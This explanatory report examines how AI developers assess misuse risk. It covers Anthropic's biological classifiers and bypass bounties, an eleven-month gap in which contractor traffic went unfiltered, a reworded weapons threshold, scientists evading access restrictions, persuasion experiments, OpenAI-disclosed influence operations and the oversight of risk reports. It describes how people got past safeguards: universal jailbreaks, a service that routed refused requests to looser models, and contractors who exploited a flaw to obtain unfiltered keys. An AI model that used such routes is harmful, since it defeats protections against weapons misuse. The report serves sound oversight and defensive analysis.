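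Anthropic makes an inability argument for the weaker models, which is that even someone with full access would get little help from them. Deloitte's biosecurity staff supported this after three days of testing, judging that Sonnet 4 was somewhat better than its predecessor but not by enough to increase harm, while Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. But the weaker models did not fall far short on every test. Haiku 4.5 came within 0.04 of the threshold on the first virology task, and the weaker models also beat human experts on the image questions. The argument therefore depends on the longer tasks and the planning trial predicting real help better than tests of knowledge do.

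Anthropic says its stronger models may have reached the level at which AI significantly helps people with a basic technical background, and it protects these models as though they had. The case for low risk then depends on safeguards rather than on the models' inability to help. The main safeguards are classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic reasons that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a bypass would have to work on almost any relevant question, keep working, and leave the model's answers about as good as before. Most of the bypasses its testers found appeared to make the answers worse, sometimes much worse.

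The assumption about time is important because someone might need only one long session to get a complete plan to work from. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility and is less confident in its safeguards if it is true. Even a slow project doesn't need help every day. In an earlier analysis, Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known bypass to be available on at most one day in five to ten. A 90-day project could then include 9 to 18 such days, enough to ask dozens of saved-up questions. The low rating makes more sense given the later finding that Anthropic knew of no such public bypass at any time since May 2025.

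Some of that evidence comes from a programme in which Anthropic offers up to $45,000 for a new universal bypass. More than 100 people a month have taken part. They work on eight test questions, fewer than a real project would involve, so their success could overstate how useful a bypass would be. Outside testers and participants found some working bypasses, and Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix them. It was still fixing the most recent one at the time of the report.

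Anthropic also pays threat intelligence companies to search hidden parts of the internet for bypasses and for stolen access to exempt accounts. The companies had found no universal bypass for sale, but Anthropic says it is hard to know whether none existed or the companies could not get into the places where people would trade them.

The value of the finding depends on how likely the searchers were to find such a trade if it existed. Suppose an assessor starts with a 30% probability that it does. If the searchers would have found it 90% of the time, their failure lowers the probability to about 4%. If they would have found it 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 26%. Anthropic could roughly estimate the searchers' detection rate by checking how often they find leaked access keys that it already knows about.

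The report considers other ways to get sustained help, including privately discovered bypasses, theft of the model and misuse of an approved exemption. One large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and a few hundred other users also had them, not counting government users with security clearances. Anthropic considers each route unlikely but doesn't estimate the chance that at least one would work. If six independent routes each had a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is about 11%, so several unlikely routes can together create a risk worth measuring.

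Anthropic had planned to check conversations after the fact with slower classifiers, which could be more accurate than the blocking classifiers that have to respond immediately. By February it had made this a lower priority because the results had not been useful enough to act on. With less checking after the fact, Anthropic would be less likely to notice misuse that the blocking classifiers missed, so the absence of observed cases became less informative. The change might matter little to safety if the blocking classifiers worked.

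Anthropic applied the rating to both marginal and absolute risk, without giving a probability or an upper bound.

The rating was higher for entirely new weapons, where the concern is better-funded groups, including teams with experts. It was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on questions about creative biological engineering, compared with 0.14 for people with doctorates, and Opus 4.5 did better than experts at analysing biological data. The trials with people were more reassuring. Experts with doctorates who tried to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus made 5.6 critical failures on average, and Anthropic's threshold for ruling out the danger was at least 1.8. If failures occurred at random, about one attempt in 270 would be free of them at an average of 5.6, compared with one in six at 1.8. The only safeguard the report lists for this threat is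 continuing to monitor what the models can do, though classifiers may be added later.

### The eleven months without filters

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, showed that the February argument had left out a large group of users. These were people Anthropic pays through outside companies to converse with its models and judge the answers, which it uses in training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the biological classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

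Outside companies had vetted the contractors, but many of those companies could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. Most of the contractors could hold open conversations with the models, not just rate prepared answers. A setting intended for Anthropic's internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so the detection rate for this traffic was effectively zero until someone reviewed the conversations.

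The February report had discussed exemptions for about 10,000 people at one company but had not considered the contractors, of whom there were five times as many. Anthropic regularly tested whether its classifiers blocked the same material on its own service as on Amazon's and Google's, but those tests would not have revealed the gap because they compared only the services that customers use. The evidence about how well the classifiers worked may have been accurate, but it did not apply to everyone with access to the models.

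Once Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to try to elicit harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the 378. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

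Staff may have missed misuse because of how they chose which conversations to read. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the outside companies, and that a job testing for harmful answers would have given the necessary access. Such a person's conversations would be among the 378 from which staff read a random 30. Finding no misuse in those 30 still allows, at 95% confidence, for up to about 34 cases among the 378. Reading them all would have taken little more work and would have covered the most suspicious route. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's commentary, describes the check as covering retained transcripts, so the check would have missed any conversations that Anthropic had already deleted.

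Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and the number of people involved was small. Even at Righetti's highest rate of willingness, which is for people with biology doctorates, a group of 50,000 would include about 0.015 people a year who tried to make such a weapon. This calculation assumes that contractors are no more dangerous than other people, so it doesn't cover someone who took the job to get access.

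A second failure affected the same contractor platforms. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had used a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use one of these models, Mythos Preview, without biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

The company then raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. This matters more for the estimate than the lack of misuse in the contractors' conversations. An assessment of safeguards needs some allowance for users or services that nobody has thought to check, such as the 50,000 people Anthropic's first report on this risk missed.

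### A different threshold for new weapons

Anthropic also changed its capability threshold for new chemical and biological weapons on 26 May, "to better track the threat model of concern", according to the change log for its scaling policy (Anthropic, 2026). The old wording, according to The Next Web, covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant actors. The new wording covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report accepts that Anthropic's models may significantly help such actors but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold.

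By this account, the models could plausibly have crossed the old threshold but have not crossed the new one. One argument for the change is that almost any capable research tool could help a well-funded team in some way, so the old wording might have been too broad to separate dangerous models from useful ones. Another is that a team that already has money and laboratories could plausibly still be held back because it cannot recruit a world-class expert.

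The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts a model replacing scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one, since a model might instead help ordinary scientists work much faster or try many more designs. He also argues that developers should need much stronger reasons than they do now to loosen a threshold, especially when a model may be about to cross it, because a commitment made in advance otherwise has little force.

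The rewording did not change any model's capabilities, so it should not change an estimate of harm. To keep results comparable over time, an assessor can report each new model's result under both wordings. For current models, the result would be "possibly met" under the old wording and "not met" under the new one.

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic says that tests of its 2025 models clearly showed the models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It no longer considers the evidence clear enough to say this of its current models, so it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict many more questions than before, including some that legitimate researchers would ask.

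### The scientists in the usage records

The September report also contains five cases of biological research that Anthropic considered possible misuse. To its knowledge, no private company had previously published such evidence from its own platform. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* went further than Anthropic, saying that researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons. Because Anthropic claims only that the work could support such development, an assessor should not count these cases as five attempts in the identity for added harm.

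| Case | What the user wanted | What the safeguards did | Help from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application to alter a virus, for work at a military institute | Blocked the requests | None with the blocked requests, but some later editing of related research |
| 2 | Several weeks of planning for experiments on a virus with pandemic potential | Confined the user to the weakest models | Limited, mostly with data analysis and study design |
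| 3 | A complete grant application to study how a family of viruses evades immunity | Allowed it, since the stated aim was to weaken the virus | A full draft in about an hour |
| 4 | A collection of natural toxins and a system for designing new ones, with medical aims | Largely allowed it | Substantial technical work |
| 5 | Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Largely allowed it | Technical work and vaguely worded progress reports |

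In each case, the user had deliberately got round Anthropic's restrictions on where people may use its models, but this is weak evidence that the user intended to harm anyone. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve would have to do the same to get help with a vaccine. The military institute in the first case and the request for vagueness in the fifth are more specific warning signs, although people can also want secrecy for commercial or political reasons.

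Even the researchers may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An investigator looking for stated malicious intent would have found none in most of their conversations, but someone who openly asks for a weapon is probably not very sophisticated.

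The users in these cases already had training, and evidence linked several of them to institutions, state funding or laboratories. They wanted help analysing data, designing studies and writing applications. These cases cast doubt on the idea that the main danger is a lone novice. Anthropic designed its biological classifiers largely to stop beginners from learning how to make known weapons. In the last two cases, the classifier allowed the work because it concerned new compounds, which could become medicines or poisons, rather than the known weapons it was built to restrict.

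The expert users also weaken the inability argument for models with basic protections. Tests showed that Sonnet 4 could not help a beginner enough, but the researcher in the second case was an expert, and exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help, much less than a stronger model would have. This is good evidence that the classifiers on the stronger models were useful, but Anthropic had no comparison group for its judgement, and a trial of novices can't provide one for an expert.

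In the first case, the researchers reached Claude through a service that switched to other companies' models, which had looser safeguards, for requests Claude would refuse. The service's operator also regained access to Claude within days of Anthropic's ban. Blocking the requests denied the researchers Claude's help, but it may have had little effect on the research. Anthropic shared its findings with the other developers, and this could reduce the total risk more than the ban alone.

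We can't conclude from these records that novices are less dangerous than experts, because Anthropic chose the five cases as illustrations. It also searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of states it considers adversaries and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had harmful uses. That search was unlikely to find a novice working alone at home. Multiplying 35 by 12 also wouldn't give a yearly total, because many of the same projects would probably appear every month.

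Novices may become the larger group of attackers only once AI gives them much more help. At Righetti's central values, people with biology doctorates account for about three-quarters of expected attacks today, but only about a fifth after the assumed AI help. Those values leave out state programmes, which need a separate estimate. A state may already be likely to succeed without the model, and the model might mainly save it time or let it work on more designs at once.

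Testing for that kind of uplift requires experienced researchers to do harmless but comparable projects while evaluators record how long each stage takes and how often an outside expert has to step in. Anthropic's trials with doctoral-level experts are a start, but a count of critical failures doesn't measure time saved. Usage records can help evaluators choose realistic tasks because they show which parts of the work scientists hand to a model.

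Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that researchers connected with states of concern regularly evade its controls to do work that could also be used for harm, but not as evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude's help. Because a classifier often can't tell good purposes from bad in such work, the company wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. Assessors would then have better information about who is using the model. This policy would not have closed the contractor gap, in which Anthropic had left the checking to other companies.

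## Influence operations: persuasive models and campaigns of varying reach

An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. It usually leaves more public evidence than an attempt to build a weapon, because its content has to reach an audience. In 2026, a large experiment found AI models more persuasive than champion debaters. But most of the campaigns OpenAI described that year had little visible effect, and the one with the greatest reach used ChatGPT mainly for office paperwork.

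### The persuasion experiments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI and the University of Oxford, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned a person or an AI model as the persuader and didn't tell the participant which. A control group discussed a non-political topic with a model.

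| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion beyond the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

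The debaters were skilled and well prepared. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants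 were poor at noticing false claims.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the model raised donations by 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on opinions, or the effect of either the models or the humans on donations.

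### What the experiments leave out

These conditions are very different from those of a social media feed. The participants had agreed to take part, were being paid, and had only one conversation to follow. At the median of six exchanges, someone talking to a model would receive nearly 1,800 words of argument, while a person scrolling past a post may read none of it. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that such conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. If a post has 50 readers, doubling its effect on each reader does no more than reaching another 50 people.

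The experiment with slower, shorter replies is probably a better guide to comments on social media. Under those limits, the models were no more persuasive than the best debaters, but they still shifted opinions about twice as far as ordinary online workers had. An operator whose staff write poor English could gain a lot from using such a model.

The experiments compare a model working alone with a person working alone, so they don't directly measure how much a model helps an influence team. The results also average over six models from four developers, so an operator banned from one of them would probably have a good substitute.

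### Rating how far a campaign spread

OpenAI rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. "Breakout" means spreading beyond the operation's own accounts to real communities.

| Category | What the evidence shows | Activity that OpenAI placed there in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no breakout | "Tech and Tariffs" |
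| 2 | Several platforms without breakout, or one platform with breakout | "Bogus Bylines", social media comments |
| 3 | Several platforms, with breakout | The fake think tank, at the lower end |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry the content | "Bogus Bylines", articles |
| 5 | Politicians or celebrities amplify it | "Dark Clark" |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None of the five operations described below |

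An assessor needs evidence from outside the developer's service to assign a category. The developer's records contain the text the model produced, and investigators can search for it online. They then check which accounts posted it, whether the people sharing it seem real, and whether any news outlet or public figure repeated it. The category is the highest level this evidence supports. The campaign's actual level may be higher, since the search can miss text the operators rewrote and anything they sent privately.

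Like the score for banned accounts in the cyber study, the categories only rank cases. They also describe where content appeared, not whether anyone believed it. In a 2025 case, OpenAI assigned Category 4 because the operators placed articles on widely read Latin American news sites, although it could not tell how many people engaged with the articles.

### Five operations from OpenAI's 2026 reports

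OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that the company disclosed in June. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers the fake think tank, which called itself the International Burke Institute. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) covers Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) lists four other covert influence operations.

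| Operation and likely origin | What the model did | What the operators did without it | Reach that OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Data Center Bandwagon", China | Wrote comments and made images blaming data centres for electricity bills; wrote code to automate logins | Posted through fake accounts, with links to genuine news stories | No meaningful breakout |
| "Tech and Tariffs", China | Wrote short comments and drew cartoons against US tariffs and technology policy | Posted through fake accounts on X; a linked network falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked | Little or no engagement with most posts |
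| International Burke Institute, Russia | Wrote social media posts and replies promoting the institute; drew logos for Telegram channels | Filled a website with copied research and a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia | Few views for typical posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most of its Telegram channels |
| Dark Clark, Russia | Mostly wrote reports for superiors; also translated, edited and produced some fake material | Ran a research centre with paid staff, posed as officials and placed stories in the press | Public comment by politicians in several countries |
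| Bogus Bylines, Iran | Polished articles, wrote pitches to editors and produced batches of comments | Gave some of its seven invented journalists social media accounts | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; little engagement with comments |

OpenAI could have been tempted to exaggerate the threat in the June cases, since one campaign attacked the data centres its business depends on and the other was linked to false stories about its product. It nevertheless reported that neither campaign had gained much genuine engagement, which makes that finding more credible.

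Outsiders could check part of the August case. Fortune (2026) contacted a woman listed as an author on the institute's website, who hadn't known it was using her name. Some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that UNICEF denied being a partner of the institute. The institute maintains that it is a real think tank. OpenAI could not establish how the Russian operators were connected to the institute or to the few people in Israel who appeared to represent it.

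### How Dark Clark reached Category 5

Dark Clark earned its rating through conventional deception. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to organise activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

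The operation also drew a public denial from Bolivia's government. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian newspaper article based on NBC's reporting, describes a fake recording in which an official of the state water company seemed to say that the government would cut off La Paz's water. The denial is good evidence that people had heard the recording, but not that they believed it.

The operators also ran the Social Research Center, under the invented name Mia Clark. Lautman writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre, many with original research. The centre's researchers in Latin America apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

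The Breakout Scale rates an entire operation, including everything its operators did without AI, so a Category 5 rating doesn't measure how much the model contributed. OpenAI compared the research centre to a Russian operation from 2020 that had posed as an independent news outlet, so this kind of front was possible before ChatGPT. The model probably helped with translation and editing, but the Peruvian plan depended mainly on schools believing that an education authority had written to them.

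Using the model to write internal reports could still add some harm by freeing staff for other work. As an invented example, suppose operators spent 20% of their time on reports and the model cut that to 10%. Their time for campaigns would rise from 80% to 90%, enough to run 12.5% more campaigns. An assessor would enter this in the identity as extra attempts, not as a higher chance of success.

According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, none of the five operations that OpenAI disclosed in May 2024 rated above Category 2. The later Category 5 rating does not show that better models made influence operations more effective, because the steps that led to the higher rating relied little on the model.

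### Why operators' claims need checking

The internal reports gave OpenAI the operators' own account of their results, which usage records rarely contain. But people who report to a superior have a reason to exaggerate. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Dark Clark operators asked the model to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. OpenAI could not confirm all their claims. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* says that the Iranian operation's internal reports seemed to inflate its effectiveness through misleading calculations.

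An assessor can use such claims as leads and check each link separately. For the Peruvian story, the assessor would first confirm that the school event took place, that newspapers covered it and that the politician responded. Even then, the operators could have read about the event and claimed to have caused it. Their claim is much stronger if they drafted instructions to the school before the event than if the event first appears in their records after a newspaper covered it. Emails recovered from the school would be even stronger evidence.

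### Was distribution the bottleneck?

In most of these operations, reaching real people seems to have been harder than writing the content. Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview published by LAist that AI could increase the volume of content and improve translations, but did not solve the problem of distribution.

The Burke Institute's material varied widely in quality, which gives some evidence that the model could improve the operators' disguise. They told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. They wrote the website without ChatGPT, and it called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", apparently because a machine translator had left the Slavic word for traffic light in place. Typical posts still drew few views.

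Bogus Bylines is a closer comparison because the same operators used the same company's models for articles and comments. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that the articles reached Category 4 and the comments only Category 2. The articles had an advantage because they appeared in outlets that already had readers. Part of the gap comes from the scale itself, because an article in a mainstream outlet qualifies for Category 4 even if hardly anyone reads it. KJZZ reports OpenAI's broader finding that campaigns aimed at established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

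However, better writing can sometimes help with distribution too. The Iranian operators used the model to write pitches, and an editor may reject a pitch in clumsy English. The model may therefore have added more to Bogus Bylines than to Dark Clark, although Dark Clark rated higher. An assessor could test this by pitching the same harmless articles to willing editors, with and without the model's help, and comparing how many they accept.

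The records support the claim that many campaigns failed to reach an audience, but they don't show how persuasive the content was to those who saw it. None of the ratings depended on a survey of readers, and the Polish politician's response drew on tensions that existed long before the operation.

### Campaigns that nobody caught

Distribution may also look harder than it is because of which campaigns OpenAI catches. An operator who asks for large batches of political comments is easy to notice, while one who asks for help with a single article looks like an ordinary journalist. Suppose 80 campaigns fail to find an audience and 20 succeed, and OpenAI catches half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes. It would catch 40 failures and 2 successes, so about 95% of its cases would be failures, compared with 80% of all campaigns.

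Detection might instead favour successful campaigns, because journalists and fact-checkers notice them, though success does not guarantee quick discovery. The articles from Bogus Bylines that OpenAI identified date back to July 2025, about fifteen months before the company's report. Dark Clark's operators might also have stayed hidden longer if they hadn't used ChatGPT for their reports. Darren Linvill, who researches online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught.

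Some operators may leave no record with the developers of hosted models. OpenAI says a Chinese strategy it described in February emphasised locally run Chinese open-weight models. Such models could well be good enough to write the short comments in the June campaigns, so the cases developers report may underrepresent operators who follow that strategy.

As a check, investigators could rate the reach of influence operations that social media companies or journalists discovered without a developer's help, and look for signs of AI in their content. If the ones that used AI had spread much further than those in OpenAI's reports, the view that AI does little for distribution would need revising. Investigators would still have to find out whether the wider reach was due to the model or to something else, such as paid advertising.

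### Persuasion in private conversations

The case that a model's persuasiveness matters is strongest for private conversations, because they are closest to what the experiments tested. Hackenburg and colleagues write that political campaigns and covert operations reportedly already use AI to hold two-way text conversations, citing news coverage, a company's case study and Anthropic's September 2026 report. Anthropic says the misuse it disrupted included influence operations, and the actors behind the misuse included state propaganda institutions.

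Labour has often limited this kind of persuasion. A person would need about 233 hours to hold 1,000 conversations of 14 minutes, one at a time, which would cost roughly £7,000 at the debaters' basic rate of £30 an hour. A model can hold many at once, but the operator still has to find people willing to talk. If one person in 1,000 stayed for a full conversation, 1,000 conversations would require a million contacts, and a messaging service might well notice that many unsolicited messages. Finding willing people would be easier for an operator who already runs a popular channel.

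The models' average effect on opinions was large immediately after a conversation but had mostly disappeared within months. A campaign just before a vote could therefore have more influence than the ten-month result suggests, although none of the experiments measured voting. Repeated conversations might also sustain the effect, a question Hackenburg and colleagues leave for future research.

The Breakout Scale would miss most of this activity. An operation that changed 50,000 people's minds in private chats on one service might rate only Category 1, because nothing it wrote appeared in public. If the operator used a hosted model, the developer's records could be unusually informative, because the model must receive each person's replies to answer them. An assessor could see how many people responded, how long they stayed and how many said they had changed their minds. With an open-weight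 model, that evidence would exist only on the operator's computers and with the messaging service, which can't read it if the chats are end-to-end encrypted.

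## Reporting and checking the assessment

Outsiders can judge a developer's estimate of misuse only from what the developer publishes. A short public statement can mislead them about the harm even if every detail is accurate.

### What an assessment must disclose

Suppose a developer writes, "We banned 450 accounts for cyberattacks this year, up from 300 last year. Our new model completed 3 of 10 simulated attacks, and we believe it adds little risk." Statements of this form are common, but a reader needs eight more facts to interpret this one.

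The report gives the path to harm first, because "cyberattacks" may cover two unrelated kinds of evidence. If the users of most of the 450 accounts wanted help writing malware, but the simulation tested movement inside a network, the reader can't combine the two figures.

A result of 3 successes in 10 attempts could be reassuring or alarming, depending on the test conditions. An attacker who can retry freely will succeed more than 30% of the time. If the testers left the safeguards on, some of the 7 failures may have been refusals.

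A developer that says its model "adds little risk" also needs to say what it compared the model with. In the invoice example, the added harm was more than three times as large when compared with no AI as when compared with an open-weight model. If the developer doesn't name the comparison, it can choose the smaller figure without anyone noticing.

The rise from 300 bans to 450 is hard to interpret without the number of users and the detection rate. If active accounts doubled over the year, the banned share fell by a quarter. If the detection rate doubled instead, the estimated number of malicious accounts fell by a quarter. The developer should explain how it measured the detection rate, because when a kind of misuse is rare, even a small classifier error rate can produce more false flags than there are real cases.

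The developer should also list the services and customers whose conversations it did not monitor. It has no measured detection rate for them, and a reader who assumes full coverage will take the lack of cases as evidence of little misuse. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report left out 50,000 contractors in this way.

Omitting the range can hide how close an estimate is to a threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, with a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. A misuse estimate just under a limit could mislead in the same way if reported without its range.

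Finally, the developer should state in advance a finding that would change its verdict, because otherwise it can explain away whatever happens next. For example, it could say that it will tighten its safeguards if more than 10 of 100 targeted firms report a break-in.

### The developer as its own judge

The developer holds the records of users' conversations, runs many of the tests and decides when to release the model. A high estimate could delay a product or force the company to pay for more safeguards. The company can produce a low estimate without lying by choosing among many defensible methods, and outsiders won't see the alternatives. In Anthropic's cyber study, for instance, its own staff caught, selected and scored the 832 accounts.

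This conflict of interest matters most when the evidence is unclear, because the verdict then depends heavily on who is judging. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote that quick tests of its models' biological knowledge could no longer support a strong argument that the risk was low, but that they didn't show the risk was high either.

An outside reviewer may judge differently from the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

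### Reasons for secrecy, and ways round them

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of the evidence. Conversations contain personal and business information. If a developer published a table showing that its monitoring catches 90% of phishing but 20% of malware development, attackers would learn which requests are safest to make. Publishing details of an open investigation could prompt its targets to delete their files and move to another service.

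Developers also cite commercial secrecy as a reason to withhold information. Anthropic removed a great deal from METR's study of the company's research speed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. This argument is much weaker for misuse figures, because knowing how many fraudsters a company banned doesn't help a rival train a model.

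A developer can publish a redacted report that omits the technique an attacker used but keeps the number of accounts and the method of counting. However, the developer may remove too much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Readers could see METR's main conclusions but could not check much of the reasoning.

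Another option is to let reviewers see the evidence in confidence. A reviewer could read a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, with names removed, and publish only the error rates. Reviewers would have to protect what they saw. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

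Giving reviewers access creates another target for attackers. METR (2026) reported that someone stole one of its keys to public models in March and that attackers probed its systems in May, trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses.

Developers could reveal less by pooling their statistics. Several of them could send counts to one trusted body, using the same definition of an attempt, and the body could remove duplicates and publish the totals. If three companies reported 400, 300 and 200 malicious groups, and 150 of those entries were repeats of a group already counted, the total would be 750 groups, not 900. Publishing the detection rate as a broad range, such as "20% to 40% of cyber misuse", would do little to help an attacker choose a technique. Delaying publication by some months would usually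 be enough to protect active investigations.

These methods address most objections to disclosure. Privacy is a strong reason not to publish conversations, but the developer can still report how many it searched without compromising privacy.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats considered, the test results, the safeguards and how well they work, and the remaining risk. Anthropic must explain whether the benefits justify that risk and report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described last time. It must disclose every redaction but only aims to give a reason for each. Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* in March 2026 that no other leading AI company explained its decisions to proceed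 in such a structured way.

The required contents don't specifically include usage data, so Anthropic could meet the requirements without reporting the number of attempts, a detection rate or how many conversations it searched. The policy's capability thresholds also leave out cyberattacks, and Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed earlier references to them. A risk report could therefore omit cyber misuse, even though Anthropic has banned hundreds of accounts for it.

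The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that a public reader could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether the redactions are that extensive. A model that was dangerous only because it could help make biological weapons would not trigger a review, however heavily Anthropic redacted the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require outside review, but it was running pilots.

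The rules are stricter once a full review begins. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They receive a version with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the reasoning and the redactions, and they can publish their disagreements without revealing confidential information.

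Roughly once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This party could find that every report was on time without considering whether the conclusions were right.

Readers should check what a reviewer examined. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered part of the February report that relied substantially on unpublished evidence. METR had seen some of that evidence but did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold it from the public.

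### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Later that month, both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with independent evaluators or auditors.

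On 15 October, Anthropic announced its first arrangement with an independent evaluator in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings. METR may publicly criticise the redactions without revealing what was removed.

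METR still can't see customer data. That presumably includes the text of conversations, in which case METR can't reread a sample of flagged ones to check how many were flagged correctly. It could, however, examine Anthropic's methods and summary figures and ask staff which services they don't monitor. These checks might have exposed the contractor gap, but they would not provide an independent estimate of the detection rate.

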